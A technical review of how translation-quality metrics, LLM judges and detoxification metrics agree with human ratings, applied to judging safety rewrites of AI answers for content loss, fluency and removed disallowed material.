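Within each row, adequacy falls by one point for every point that fluency rises. But across all nine translations the correlation is about 0.96, mostly because easy sentences get high scores for both and hard sentences get low scores for both.

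Lim and colleagues report two German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book." One used the exact verb for "issued", but in a tense that belongs to formal writing, and scored 25 out of 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency. The other used the German for "gave" and scored 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency.

Lim and colleagues also explain why good translations should show this pattern. A translation model can estimate accuracy as the probability of the source given the translation, *p(x|y)*, and fluency as the probability of the translation on its own, *p(y)*. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to *p(y|x)*, the probability of the translation given the source. Among candidates with similar *p(y|x)*, the product is nearly constant, so one factor can be higher only if the other is lower. Bad translations don't have this constraint and can be poor on both.

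The model's estimates and the human ratings both showed a conflict between adequacy and fluency in most segments, but they differed on where it was strongest. The theory therefore does not reliably predict which sentences will be most affected.

A safety team could easily be misled in the same way. The team has to choose between rewrites of the same draft, and the smoother of two rewrites of the answer to the tenant may be the one that omits the deadline. Averaging over thousands of drafts can hide this problem. Simple answers keep their meaning when rewritten and also read well, so a fluency score may look like a fair substitute for checking content.

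### Which quality the standard comparison rewards

When researchers add two quality scores, the one that varies more across systems has more influence on the ranking. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, examined this effect in WMT's meta-evaluation, where the human score is the MQM total. They computed separate adequacy and fluency scores for five WMT data sets from 2023 and 2024. In 26 to 33 percent of system pairs, one system had better adequacy and the other better fluency. The system with better adequacy had the better MQM total in 86 percent of those pairs. The meta-evaluation therefore rewards metrics that are sensitive to adequacy.

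Shayegh and colleagues distinguish two causes. MQM and its annotators may treat errors of meaning as more serious, a judgment about quality that the researchers chose to keep. The systems in the test may also happen to differ more in adequacy than in fluency. If every system wrote equally good German, fluency could not affect the ranking, however much readers cared about it.

To even out the second influence, they assembled artificial systems from the existing translations. The first contained the most adequate translation of every segment, the next contained the second most adequate, and so on. They built a second series the same way, ordered by fluency. Testing the same metrics on both series together changed their rankings considerably. CometKiwi 22 XXL, which heavily favors adequacy, fell from first to seventh of 13 metrics, while a more balanced version of MetricX rose from seventh to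 third.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticise these artificial systems as unrealistic, since no real system always produces the third-best translation. They keep the real systems and give some more weight than others, so as to reach a chosen value of

*β* = *σ²ₐ* / (*σ²ₐ* + *σ²f*)

Here *σ²ₐ* and *σ²f* are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. A *β* near 1 means the systems differ almost entirely in adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues found in 2025 that the variances averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, which gives a *β* of 0.75.

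Changing *β* reordered the leading metrics on Chinese-to-English data from 2023 but hardly affected their order on English-to-German data from 2024. Shayegh and Kazemi picked these two data sets to show the contrast, so we cannot infer from them how common each outcome is. If no systems in the data differ mainly in fluency, reweighting cannot create that difference. Even at a fixed *β*, metric rankings still depend on which systems are included.

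When safety rewriters are ranked by a combined score, the ranking depends on how much they differ in each quality as well as on the weights. Suppose a company gives safety, content preservation and fluency equal weight and compares five rewriters that differ widely in safety but little in the other two. The formula will rank them almost entirely by safety. If the company later compares five rewriters that all pass the safety filter, the same formula will rank them mainly by content preservation and fluency.

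### Does the theorem apply to rewriting?

Several of the theorem's assumptions carry over easily to safety rewrites. A reader can judge whether a rewrite sounds natural without seeing the draft, a draft can have many acceptable rewrites, and a safety layer could choose at random between two rewriters. The usual measures of distance also work for text in any language.

The assumption that the input leaves the best output uncertain fails for a safety rewriter. A translator of the Finnish *hän* has to guess the pronoun, but a rewriter can see whether the draft says "he" or "she". If we measure distortion against the draft, an exact copy has none, and it reads as naturally as the draft, which is usually fluent because a language model wrote it. So adequacy and fluency don't have to conflict when the draft is harmless, and any collateral loss comes from the rewriter. The uncertainty returns if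 the evaluator compares the rewrite with a human reference, because people would reword the same draft in different ways.

Drafts with disallowed content are harder because the safety layer can't simply copy them, and safety becomes a third quantity alongside adequacy and fluency. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) also adds a third quantity, in this case for restored images: the error rate of a fixed classifier that sorts them into two classes. Liu, Zhang and Xiong proved that accepting more distortion or less natural images can lower the minimum achievable error rate but never raise it.

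A safety filter is also a fixed classifier, although a restored picture should keep its class while an unsafe draft should become safe. The proof still works if we replace the error rate with the share of rewrites that the filter flags, because choosing between two rewriters by coin toss gives the average of their shares.

The curve may be flat here too, since a careful rewriter could cut the insult and the home address from the tenant's answer, keep all five permitted statements and still write good English. A conflict arises when the same words carry both permitted and disallowed content. For example, a warning not to mix two household cleaners may also reveal how to make a toxic gas. If the policy forbids revealing that, the rewriter has to make the warning vaguer. Only counting such cases in real drafts can establish how common they are.

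All this takes collateral loss as the distortion. With similarity to the whole draft, which rewards copying, every unsafe draft would produce a conflict.

Safety needs a check on each text, which a measure of naturalness does not provide. Flamich and colleagues let the evaluator choose the natural text used for comparison and suggest that it could exclude slurs, so a safety team could exclude everything its policy forbids. But the distance from that text describes the output as a whole, and a distance of 0.01 still allows one rewrite in a hundred to contain forbidden content, which may be far too many.

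### When the rewriter is a fluent language model

The trade-off may also be weaker for large language models than for other translators. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, scored 130,486 paragraphs from novels. They measured fluency by how closely the grammar resembled that of novels written in English, and faithfulness with a metric that needs no reference translation. After they controlled for paragraph length, the correlation between the two was −0.08 for human translators, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma, a language model built for translation.

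All three figures are small, and they compare paragraphs with different sources, which can hide a conflict between adequacy and fluency. The fluency measure relied on novels from 1800 to 1930, so it may score good modern English too low. The study gives no reason to expect a strong trade-off in model-written rewrites, but it does not rule one out.

A fluent rewriter creates another problem, even without a trade-off between adequacy and fluency. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) points out that an evaluator can judge fluency largely from the translation alone, but must compare it with the source to judge adequacy. The tenant might have noticed a clumsy gap, but nothing in "a reasonable time" shows that meaning was lost. High fluency scores therefore provide almost no information about collateral loss, yet they raise any average that includes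 them.

### The case for a single score

A single score is useful because a company can deploy only one rewriter for a given answer, so it has to rank the options. If the company fixes the scoring formula in advance, it cannot later advertise whichever score happened to improve. Automatic training and testing are also simpler with one target.

The theorem does not forbid any of this. It rules out a score whose best system is both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural, but a weighted sum can still express a deliberate compromise between the two. The objection is that the sum conceals what was given up. Three invented rewrites of the tenant's answer show how much it can conceal:

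| Rewrite | Permitted content kept | Fluency | Disallowed content removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, but without the deadline and the exception | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Complete, but clumsy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Complete and smooth, but with the home address left in | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The tenant would much prefer the clumsy rewrite to the smooth one, but the two have the same average score. The rewrite that exposes the landlord's address averages only slightly lower, although a safety team should reject it outright. Multiplying the scores, as detoxification researchers often do, gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so the clumsy and smooth rewrites still tie.

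Different weights would break the tie. To choose them, a team could adapt Shayegh and Kazemi's advice for setting *β*. The team would write a few pairs in which one text is slightly more complete and the other slightly smoother, decide which text in each pair is better for its users, and adjust the weights until the better text scores higher. Legal advice and small talk would probably need different weights.

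Blau and Michaeli propose a way to rule out some systems without any weights. One system *dominates* another if it is better on both qualities, and evaluators can discard every dominated system. In the table, though, each rewrite is better than each of the others on one quality, so all three would remain.

A team can then set limits on some qualities and minimise the remaining one, as the formula for *δ(P)* does. In the tenant example, it could require the removal of all disallowed content, set a minimum for fluency, and choose the rewrite with the least collateral loss. Raising the minimum fluency from 0.5 to 0.7 would change the choice from the complete but clumsy rewrite to the smooth one without the deadline. The team should therefore set the minimum before it sees the results and publish the separate scores along with its choice.

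## How well automatic metrics agree with human judges of translation

A careful reader needs minutes to compare one answer with its draft, so a company that rewrites thousands of answers a day will want a program to do most of the scoring. WMT's evaluation task tests how closely such programs, called metrics, agree with people at two levels. At the *system level*, the organisers compare the average scores of whole translation systems to see whether a metric picks the better system. At the *segment level*, they compare the scores of single passages. A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other.

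### Correlation and outliers

Before 2021, the organisers judged metrics at the system level mainly by Pearson's correlation:

*r* = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² · Σ (*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *xᵢ* is the metric's average score for system *i*, *yᵢ* is the human average, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the means over all systems. The result is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. Four invented systems show what can go wrong:

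| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 70 |
| B | 82 | 71 |
| C | 80 | 72 |
| D | 40 | 40 |

The correlation is 0.99 with all four systems included, but −1 without system D, because the metric ranks the three good systems in the reverse of the human order. The 0.99 comes almost entirely from D being much worse than the others, which is obvious without a metric. Mathur and colleagues warned in 2020 that outliers like D had led researchers to trust metrics too much.

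A test of metrics for safety rewriting could easily include such an outlier. If one rewriter refuses nearly every request, almost any metric will give it a low score for preserving content, and the metric's correlation with human judgments will be high whether or not it can tell the other rewriters apart.

### Comparing systems two at a time

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), by Tom Kocmi and other researchers, proposed *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human judges put in the same order. This measure is closer to the decision a developer faces, which is whether a new system is better than the old one. The four systems form six pairs. The metric is right about the three that include D and wrong about the other three, so its accuracy is 50 percent. WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023.

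It still treats every pair alike. If people rated A only slightly above B, another sample of texts might have reversed them, and a metric that prefers B has not made much of a mistake. In 2024 WMT adopted *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), a proposal by Thompson and colleagues that takes this uncertainty into account:

SPA = average over all system pairs of (1 − |*pₕ* − *pₘ*|)

For each pair, *pₕ* comes from a statistical test on the human scores and *pₘ* from the same test on the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 favours neither. With invented values for the four systems:

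| Pair | *pₕ* | *pₘ* | Same order? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.65 | No | 0.65 |
| A and C | 0.15 | 0.78 | No | 0.37 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.65 | No | 0.65 |
| A, B or C with D (three pairs) | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes | 1.00 each |

The average is 0.78. The metric loses most on A and C, where people were fairly sure and the metric favored the opposite order. An uninformative metric scores about 0.5, so the baseline for judging SPA values is 0.5, not zero. In the 2025 campaign, Lavie and colleagues found that SPA and pairwise accuracy ranked the metrics in much the same order, but SPA separated them into 20 statistically distinct groups and pairwise accuracy into only 10.

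### Comparing translations of the same passage

At the segment level, WMT compares only translations of the same source passage, since a low score may otherwise just mean that the source was hard to translate. Suppose annotators have scored four translations of one passage with MQM, and two metrics have scored them as well:

| Translation | Human score (MQM) | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
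| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −5 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Translations 1 and 2 are tied for the annotators, but metric 1 puts translation 2 ahead by 0.01. Many metrics produce long decimals and hardly ever give two texts exactly the same score, so they would lose every pair that people consider equal. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed *tie calibration* in 2023. Differences up to some margin count as ties, and each metric gets the margin that suits it best. The measure is then

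accuracy = (*C* + *T*) / *N*

where *C* is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, *T* is the number that both treat as ties, and *N* is the number of all pairs. With no margin, metric 1 agrees with people on five of the six pairs. With a margin of 0.01 it agrees on all six. A margin of 0.05 would be too generous, because translation 3 would then count as equal to the two perfect ones.

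Metric 2 also gets all six pairs right, although it gives the translation with a major error almost the same score as the one with a minor error. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed a measure that penalises this, called Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP):

PDP = Σ *dₓ d_y* / √(Σ *dₓ*² · Σ *d_y*²)

For each pair of translations of the same passage, *dₓ* is the difference between the metric's two scores and *d_y* is the difference between the human scores. The sums run over the pairs from all passages. Here, metric 1 has a PDP of 0.999 and metric 2 has a PDP of 0.77.

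Dilanni and Deutsch tested which errors each measure emphasises by building artificial metrics from the human annotations, each counting only one type of error. The metrics' PDP correlated more strongly with the average severity of their error type (a rank correlation of 0.74) than their calibrated accuracy did (0.30). Calibrated accuracy depended more on how common the errors were. PDP also gave more sensible rankings to repeat human annotations. When the researchers entered two further rounds of human MQM scores for English to German as if they were metrics, PDP ranked them first and second, while calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics.

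A single extreme score can distort PDP. PDP still suits safety rewriting better, because a metric that deducts as much for a changed greeting as for a lost deadline would be of little use to the tenant.

### The case against BLEU, 2022 to 2024

*Stop Using BLEU*, the report on the 2022 campaign, found that metrics trained on human ratings agreed with annotators better than word overlap did. The 2023 campaign confirmed this, and its report attributed some of the metrics' failures to bad reference translations.

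In 2024, WMT tested metrics on three language pairs, using MQM annotations by professional translators. Dilanni and Deutsch report that on the English-to-German part, the trained metrics MetricX-24 and xCOMET reached calibrated accuracies of 0.532 and 0.530. BLEU and chrF both got 0.431, barely above the 0.429 for a program that gives every translation of a passage the same score. Such a program treats all pairs as ties, so its score means that about 43 percent of the pairs were ties for the annotators.

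### The upset of 2025

The 2025 campaign reversed some of these findings. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic metrics on 16 language pairs, using output from around 20 translation systems for each pair. Annotators scored 14 of the pairs with ESA and two with MQM. Each ESA translation received two independent annotations, but the second set arrived too late for most of the analysis, so the main results are based on the first.

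These are the averages for some of the metrics on the 14 language pairs that had reference translations:

| Metric | Type | Uses a reference? | System level (SPA) | Segment level (calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge built on OpenAI's o3 | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
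| chrF | Character overlap | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | No | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained on ratings | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

LLM judges were the best at ranking translation systems. For scoring single passages, three older metrics not trained on human ratings took the top three places, including chrF, which placed second after ranking near the bottom in 2024. The trained metrics fell in the rankings for both systems and single passages.

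Claude 4 shows the gap between system-level and segment-level agreement most clearly. It ranked whole systems very well, but at the segment level it scored below the roughly 0.40 that random decimals would get. People gave equal scores to about 19 percent of the pairs, and random decimals would order half of the rest correctly. A likely reason for Claude 4's low score is that a language model asked for a mark out of 100 returns many identical round numbers. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it cannot break existing ties. The low segment-level scores of some LLM judges may therefore reflect coarse marking as well as poor judgment.

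The organisers offer several explanations for the upset, none of which they call complete. They had chosen source texts because they were hard to translate. The passages were paragraph-length, so there were fewer to score in each language, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before. Trained metrics tend to do worse on languages and kinds of text missing from their training data.

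Lavie and colleagues also checked two possible causes. Replacing SPA with plain pairwise accuracy changed little, so the new measure was not the cause. Excluding the translation systems that developers had probably tuned to automatic metrics raised COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.770 at the system level. That closed most of its gap to chrF, which stayed at 0.79, but left a larger gap to GPT-4.1, at 0.84.

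Some systems had also translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task required Cyrillic. Annotators gave many of these translations fewer than 10 points out of 100. The organisers measured how well each metric identified such failures using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flagged translations that were failures. For Serbian, the second human annotator scored 86 percent and the best metric 74 percent. COMET-22 scored 42 percent and chrF only 17 percent, even though each metric used the cut-off that worked best for it on the same data.

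The success of chrF and YiSi-1 doesn't help a safety team much, because both metrics need a human reference and a live safety rewrite doesn't have one. The team would need a reference-free metric. CometKiwi-22, a leading reference-free metric in 2022, was barely better than uninformative at ranking systems. On the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, the LLM judge GEMBA-v2 had the best system-level score, 0.764.

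### When the reference is poor

A metric that compares a translation with a reference will penalise a translation that is better than the reference. In 2025, human judges ranked the reference alone at the top in five language pairs, but mid-field in three others (between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese). Lavie and colleagues found that the three embedding and overlap metrics that had led at the segment level each had a system-level SPA about 0.15 lower in the group with weaker references. The SPA of COMET-22, which also uses the source, was 0.043 lower.

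Several LLM judges that use no reference did better in the group with poor references, by as much as 0.20, so the two groups must differ in something besides reference quality. The language pairs with poor references involve Russian, Chinese and German, which language models handle well, and the others include Icelandic and Estonian. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the references, though it is hard to see why easier languages would have made chrF worse.

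Using human-written ideal answers to score safety rewrites carries the same risk. If the tenant's ideal answer omits the exception for itemised deductions, a reference-based metric will lower the score of every rewriter that kept it.

### Metrics that lack half the information

WMT includes some *sentinel metrics*, which Perrella and colleagues introduced in 2024 and designed to fail. One kind computes its score from the source text alone, and another from the translation alone. Neither can check whether the meaning survived, so if such a metric does well in a test, the test rewards something other than detecting lost meaning.

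The source-only sentinel works by predicting which texts are hard to translate. On the 2024 English-to-German data, Dilanni and Deutsch found that it ranked 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of chrF and BERTScore, when they computed one correlation over all translations of all passages. Hard passages tend to get worse translations, so the passage alone predicts part of the score. Comparing only translations of the same passage removes this advantage, and the sentinel then ranks at or near the bottom under both calibrated accuracy and PDP.

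The translation-only sentinel is harder to eliminate. In 2024 it ranked sixth under calibrated accuracy, ahead of COMET-22, but 16th under PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that it mainly detects fluency and style errors, which are frequent but considered minor by annotators.

In 2025 this sentinel ranked low overall, as the organisers had hoped. But on single passages with references it scored 0.494, slightly higher than GPT-4.1 and far higher than the other general-purpose language models. A metric could therefore match GPT-4.1's segment-level score without comparing meanings, although this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 ignores the source.

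Safety teams can easily build both kinds of sentinel. One receives only the draft and might predict that legal answers lose more meaning than small talk. The other receives only the rewrite and might give higher scores to smooth prose. If either agrees with human ratings of collateral loss about as well as the real metric does, the team has no evidence yet that its metric detects loss.

### How large a difference has to be

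Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' average metric scores must be before there is an 80 percent chance that human scores show a statistically significant difference between the systems. They also estimated how large the difference must be for the metric's own scores to be likely to pass a significance test.

| Metric | Human scores probably differ significantly | Metric's scores probably differ significantly |
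|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| MetricX-25 | 2.9 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The thresholds in the middle column are about three to five times as large as those on the right. A COMET-22 difference of 0.008 would usually be statistically significant, which means that the metric would probably score the same system higher on another sample of similar texts, but people might not notice any difference.

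*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), which Kocmi also led, gives a much lower figure for COMET-22. It estimated that when two systems' scores differ by about 0.0056, people agree with the metric on which system is better 80 percent of the time. Part of the discrepancy comes from the studies asking different questions, since people can prefer the same system as the metric without the difference between their own scores for the two systems being significant. The 2025 texts were also longer and harder, and the languages were more varied.

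All these thresholds come from translations, so a company should not apply them to safety rewrites. It would have to collect human ratings of its own rewriters and estimate new thresholds. The organisers also warn that the thresholds do not replace significance tests or human evaluation.

### LLM judges take the lead in 2026

The latest results come from the conference of October 28 and 29, 2026, in Budapest. According to WMT26 (2026), the test covered 21 language pairs, with eight as priorities, among them English to Icelandic and English to Northern Sámi. The gold standard was contrastive ESA. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reprints official results for the eight priority pairs, and they include these:

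| Metric | System level (SPA) | Segment level (PDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLM judges now lead at both levels, and the top two use no reference translations, which is good news for safety rewriting. The organisers titled their report *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, so the largest commercial models may not be necessary.

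The improvement since 2025 has several possible causes. The language models are newer, but WMT also changed the languages, the human protocol, the way it produced references and the segment-level measure, which went from calibrated accuracy to PDP. Unlike calibrated accuracy, PDP doesn't penalise a judge merely for giving two translations the same round number. But when Dilanni and Deutsch applied both measures to the 2024 data, the LLM-based metric GEMBA-ESA ranked seventh under calibrated accuracy and ninth under PDP, so the switch alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

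The table also shows that the level of evaluation matters. chrF, which only compares strings of characters, is 0.034 behind Gemini 3.6 Flash at the system level and 0.135 behind at the segment level. The two measures have different scales, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but someone who looked only at the SPA column could conclude that chrF was nearly as good.

Tencent also built a judge, TransRubric, in which a language model goes through a list of possible faults, including incompleteness, and marks the severity of each. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it scored 0.744 at the segment level and 0.920 at the system level, compared with 0.736 and 0.924 for the plain prompt on the same model. The checklist hardly affected agreement with people, but unlike a single score, it records what is wrong with a translation.

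### Finding translations without errors

In 2026, WMT added a task that resembles the decision a safety layer makes about each answer. A program receives a source text and its translation, without a reference translation, and must decide whether the translation is free of errors and could be published as it is. WMT counts a segment as error-free if the annotator marked no errors in it and gave it a score of at least 85.

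Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because one answer may be much more common than the other. Take 100 segments of which only 10 are error-free. A program that rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time. So is a program that correctly accepts 6 of the 10 good segments and wrongly accepts 6 of the 90 bad ones. WMT therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

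*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of segments the program accepts correctly and incorrectly, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers it rejects correctly and incorrectly. An MCC of 1 means every decision is correct. For the program that rejects everything, the formula divides by zero, so the MCC is 0 by convention. The other program has *TP* = 6, *FP* = 6, *TN* = 84 and *FN* = 4, which gives 480/975, or about 0.49.

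That program would still be a poor check on safety rewrites, because half of the segments it accepts contain errors. MCC gives no special weight to wrongly accepted segments, which are the ones that would reach the tenant. WMT also plans to report *precision*, the share of accepted segments that are error-free. A safety team should probably set a minimum precision first.

Most metrics produce a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as error-free. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry that uses a general-purpose language model with a short prompt asking only for a score. They could not know how annotators would use the new contrastive protocol, so they looked for a prompt whose MCC stayed high over a wide range of cut-offs instead of choosing the one with the highest MCC on older data.

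Their caution seems justified, since Zouhar and colleagues had found that scores rise when annotators see two translations at once. A text that gets 80 on its own might therefore pass the limit of 85 when shown beside another. WMT warns against applying this limit to scores from other sources without checking it.

### Choosing a rewriter and checking one answer

A metric that picks the better of two rewriters may still be unfit to judge a single rewritten answer. Suppose rewriter A is 2 points better than rewriter B on every answer, on a 100-point scale. Suppose the metric's comparison of the two rewrites has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. For one answer, the metric will pick the better rewrite only about 54 percent of the time. If the comparisons are averaged over 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of the error falls to about 0.6 points, and the metric will pick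 A more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Averaging reduces only random errors. If the metric also adds 3 points to B's score because B writes more smoothly, it will rank the wrong rewriter higher about 94 percent of the time when scores are averaged over 1,000 answers. Adding more answers makes the wrong ranking more likely, because it reduces the noise without reducing the bias.

Experiments with single translations suggest that human scores are also very noisy. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations, three for each source text. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the standard. On average, an annotator's original scores ranked two translations in the same order as the standard in only 54.7 percent of pairs. TransRubric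 matched the standard in 59.9 percent of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators.

TransRubric was also far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs. But that figure measures how much one program's scores vary when it is rerun, while the human figure measures how much ten people differ from each other. A judge can also be consistently wrong, for example by overlooking the missing deadline every time.

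The two uses therefore need separate tests. To use the metric for choosing a rewriter, a company can check whether it ranks several rewriters as people do, leaving out any obviously bad ones. To use it for deciding whether the tenant should receive a particular rewrite, the company needs to have people mark individual rewrites for collateral loss, then count how many of the damaged ones the metric fails to flag. An SPA of 0.92 doesn't show how many it will miss, since a rewriter with an excellent average can still turn "30 days" into "a reasonable time".

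## Metrics compared with human judgments in text detoxification

Text detoxification means rewording an abusive sentence politely while keeping its meaning. It seems to have more human ratings than any other kind of safety rewriting, and its researchers took several of their metrics, such as chrF and COMET, from machine translation. It is therefore a good test of whether those metrics still match human judgments when a rewrite is supposed to remove part of the original.

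Most of the ratings come from PAN, a group of shared tasks held with the yearly CLEF conference in Europe. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The sentences came mainly from social media and were about 5 to 20 words long. "Toxic" mostly meant vulgar or profane, and the organisers tried to exclude direct hate against people or groups.

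### Reference rewrites and human ratings

For each language, people wrote polite versions of 1,000 toxic sentences to serve as references. They could skip a sentence if they saw no way to make it polite. In the original version of this procedure, other annotators checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and was no longer offensive.

To rate the competing systems, the organisers drew 100 toxic sentences per language and put three questions to crowd workers:

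| Quality | Question | Score for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Which text is more offensive, the original or the rewrite? | 1 for "the original", 0.5 for "neither", 0 for "the rewrite" |
| Content | Do the two sentences mean the same thing? | 1 for yes, 0 for no |
| Fluency | Is this sentence intelligible and correct? (yes, partially or no, asked about each text alone) | 1 if the rewrite does at least as well as the original, otherwise 0 |

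Workers had to answer 65 percent of the training and exam questions correctly, which is a low threshold when guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. They rated 17 competition entries and the organisers' three baselines, 20 systems in total. Two entries covered only English and Russian, so there are 16,600 rated pairs instead of 18,000.

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) used these pairs to test metrics. For each language, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely a metric's ranking of the rewrites matches people's ranking. They ranked rewrites of different sentences together, which WMT avoids when it scores single passages.

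They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge. They trained it on the ratings of 14 systems and tested it on the other six, along with six LLM judges without this training. Because all 20 systems rewrote the same sentences, the test measures how well the trained judge works on new rewriters, but not on new texts.

### Which metrics agreed with people

| Quality | Metric from earlier work | Proposed replacement | Untrained LLM judges |
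|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | chrF against the reference: near zero in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian | xCOMET: positive everywhere, but weak in German and Hindi | Llama 3.3 70B led in four languages, but xCOMET was clearly better in Amharic and Chinese |
| Content | Similarity between input and rewrite: best in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi | Similarity to both input and reference: no better in those five | Behind the combined similarity in six languages |
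| Toxicity | A classifier's score for the rewrite alone | The classifier's scores for input, rewrite and reference: better in every language but English | At least one judge beat the classifier in every language but Chinese |

chrF's failure on fluency is not surprising, since a perfectly natural rewrite may use other words than the reference.

xCOMET, a later relative of COMET-22, did better, but its correlations ranged only from weak to moderate. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, report that the organisers' experiments had shown a "near-perfect correlation" between xCOMET and human judgments of fluency. The results of Protasov and colleagues don't support that.

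Some of the weakness comes from the ratings. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, assembled 12,279 rated pairs for training judges, and 92 percent of the fluency scores were positive. When people give only two different scores and a metric gives every text a different one, Spearman's correlation cannot exceed

*ρ*max = √(3*p*(1 − *p*))

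where *p* is the share of positive ratings. With *p* at 0.92, even a metric that places every good text above every bad one gets only 0.47. With an even split it could reach 0.87. The limit doesn't excuse the untrained LLM judges, because they answered "yes", "partially" or "no" and could in principle have matched people exactly. All their fluency correlations were below 0.35, and the organisers decided not to use any of them for fluency.

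LLM judges agreed with human judgments more closely on toxicity than on content. The scales on the organisers' charts for these judges end at about 0.7 for toxicity and 0.6 for content, so even the best judges were far from perfect agreement. The advantage on toxicity may depend on the data. On an older Russian data set with 875 sentences and 15 systems, Protasov and colleagues found that a classifier beat both LLM judges they tried.

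Training on the ratings helped the small Llama model judge content, and it ranked at or near the top in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. It may have learned how annotators distinguish a change of tone from a change of meaning, which is partly a matter of convention. For example, in the prompt for the untrained judges, "Why do you act so bad?" is labeled as equivalent to a much ruder question, but calling a party a gang of idiots is labeled as different in meaning from saying that its members don't know their stuff.

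The trained judge may score content too high in some languages. In the 2025 competition, it gave Dang and D'Elia's system 0.96 for content in Amharic. When Dang and D'Elia checked 150 of their own Amharic pairs, they found about 30 percent of the rewrites ungrammatical or meaningless. The two samples were different, and some of the ungrammatical rewrites may have kept the content, but a safety team should investigate a gap like that before relying on such a judge.

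### Why similarity to the toxic sentence did so well

The similarity metric turns the toxic sentence and the rewrite into embeddings and measures the angle between them. Protasov and colleagues expected it to do worse than a version that also used the reference, because a good rewrite may need very different words. They suggest that annotators favored rewrites close to the original.

The content question may have encouraged this. Workers compared the rewrite with the toxic sentence, not with a reference, so they had the same two texts as the metric. The question also leaves out the fact that some loss of meaning is wanted. One pair in the organisers' materials changes "getting my ass kicked by gre practice tests" to "getting kicked by gre practice tests". A worker could reasonably say that the meaning is the same, or that the rewrite describes a physical assault. Workers who count the abuse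 as part of the meaning will mark down intended removals, as a similarity score does.

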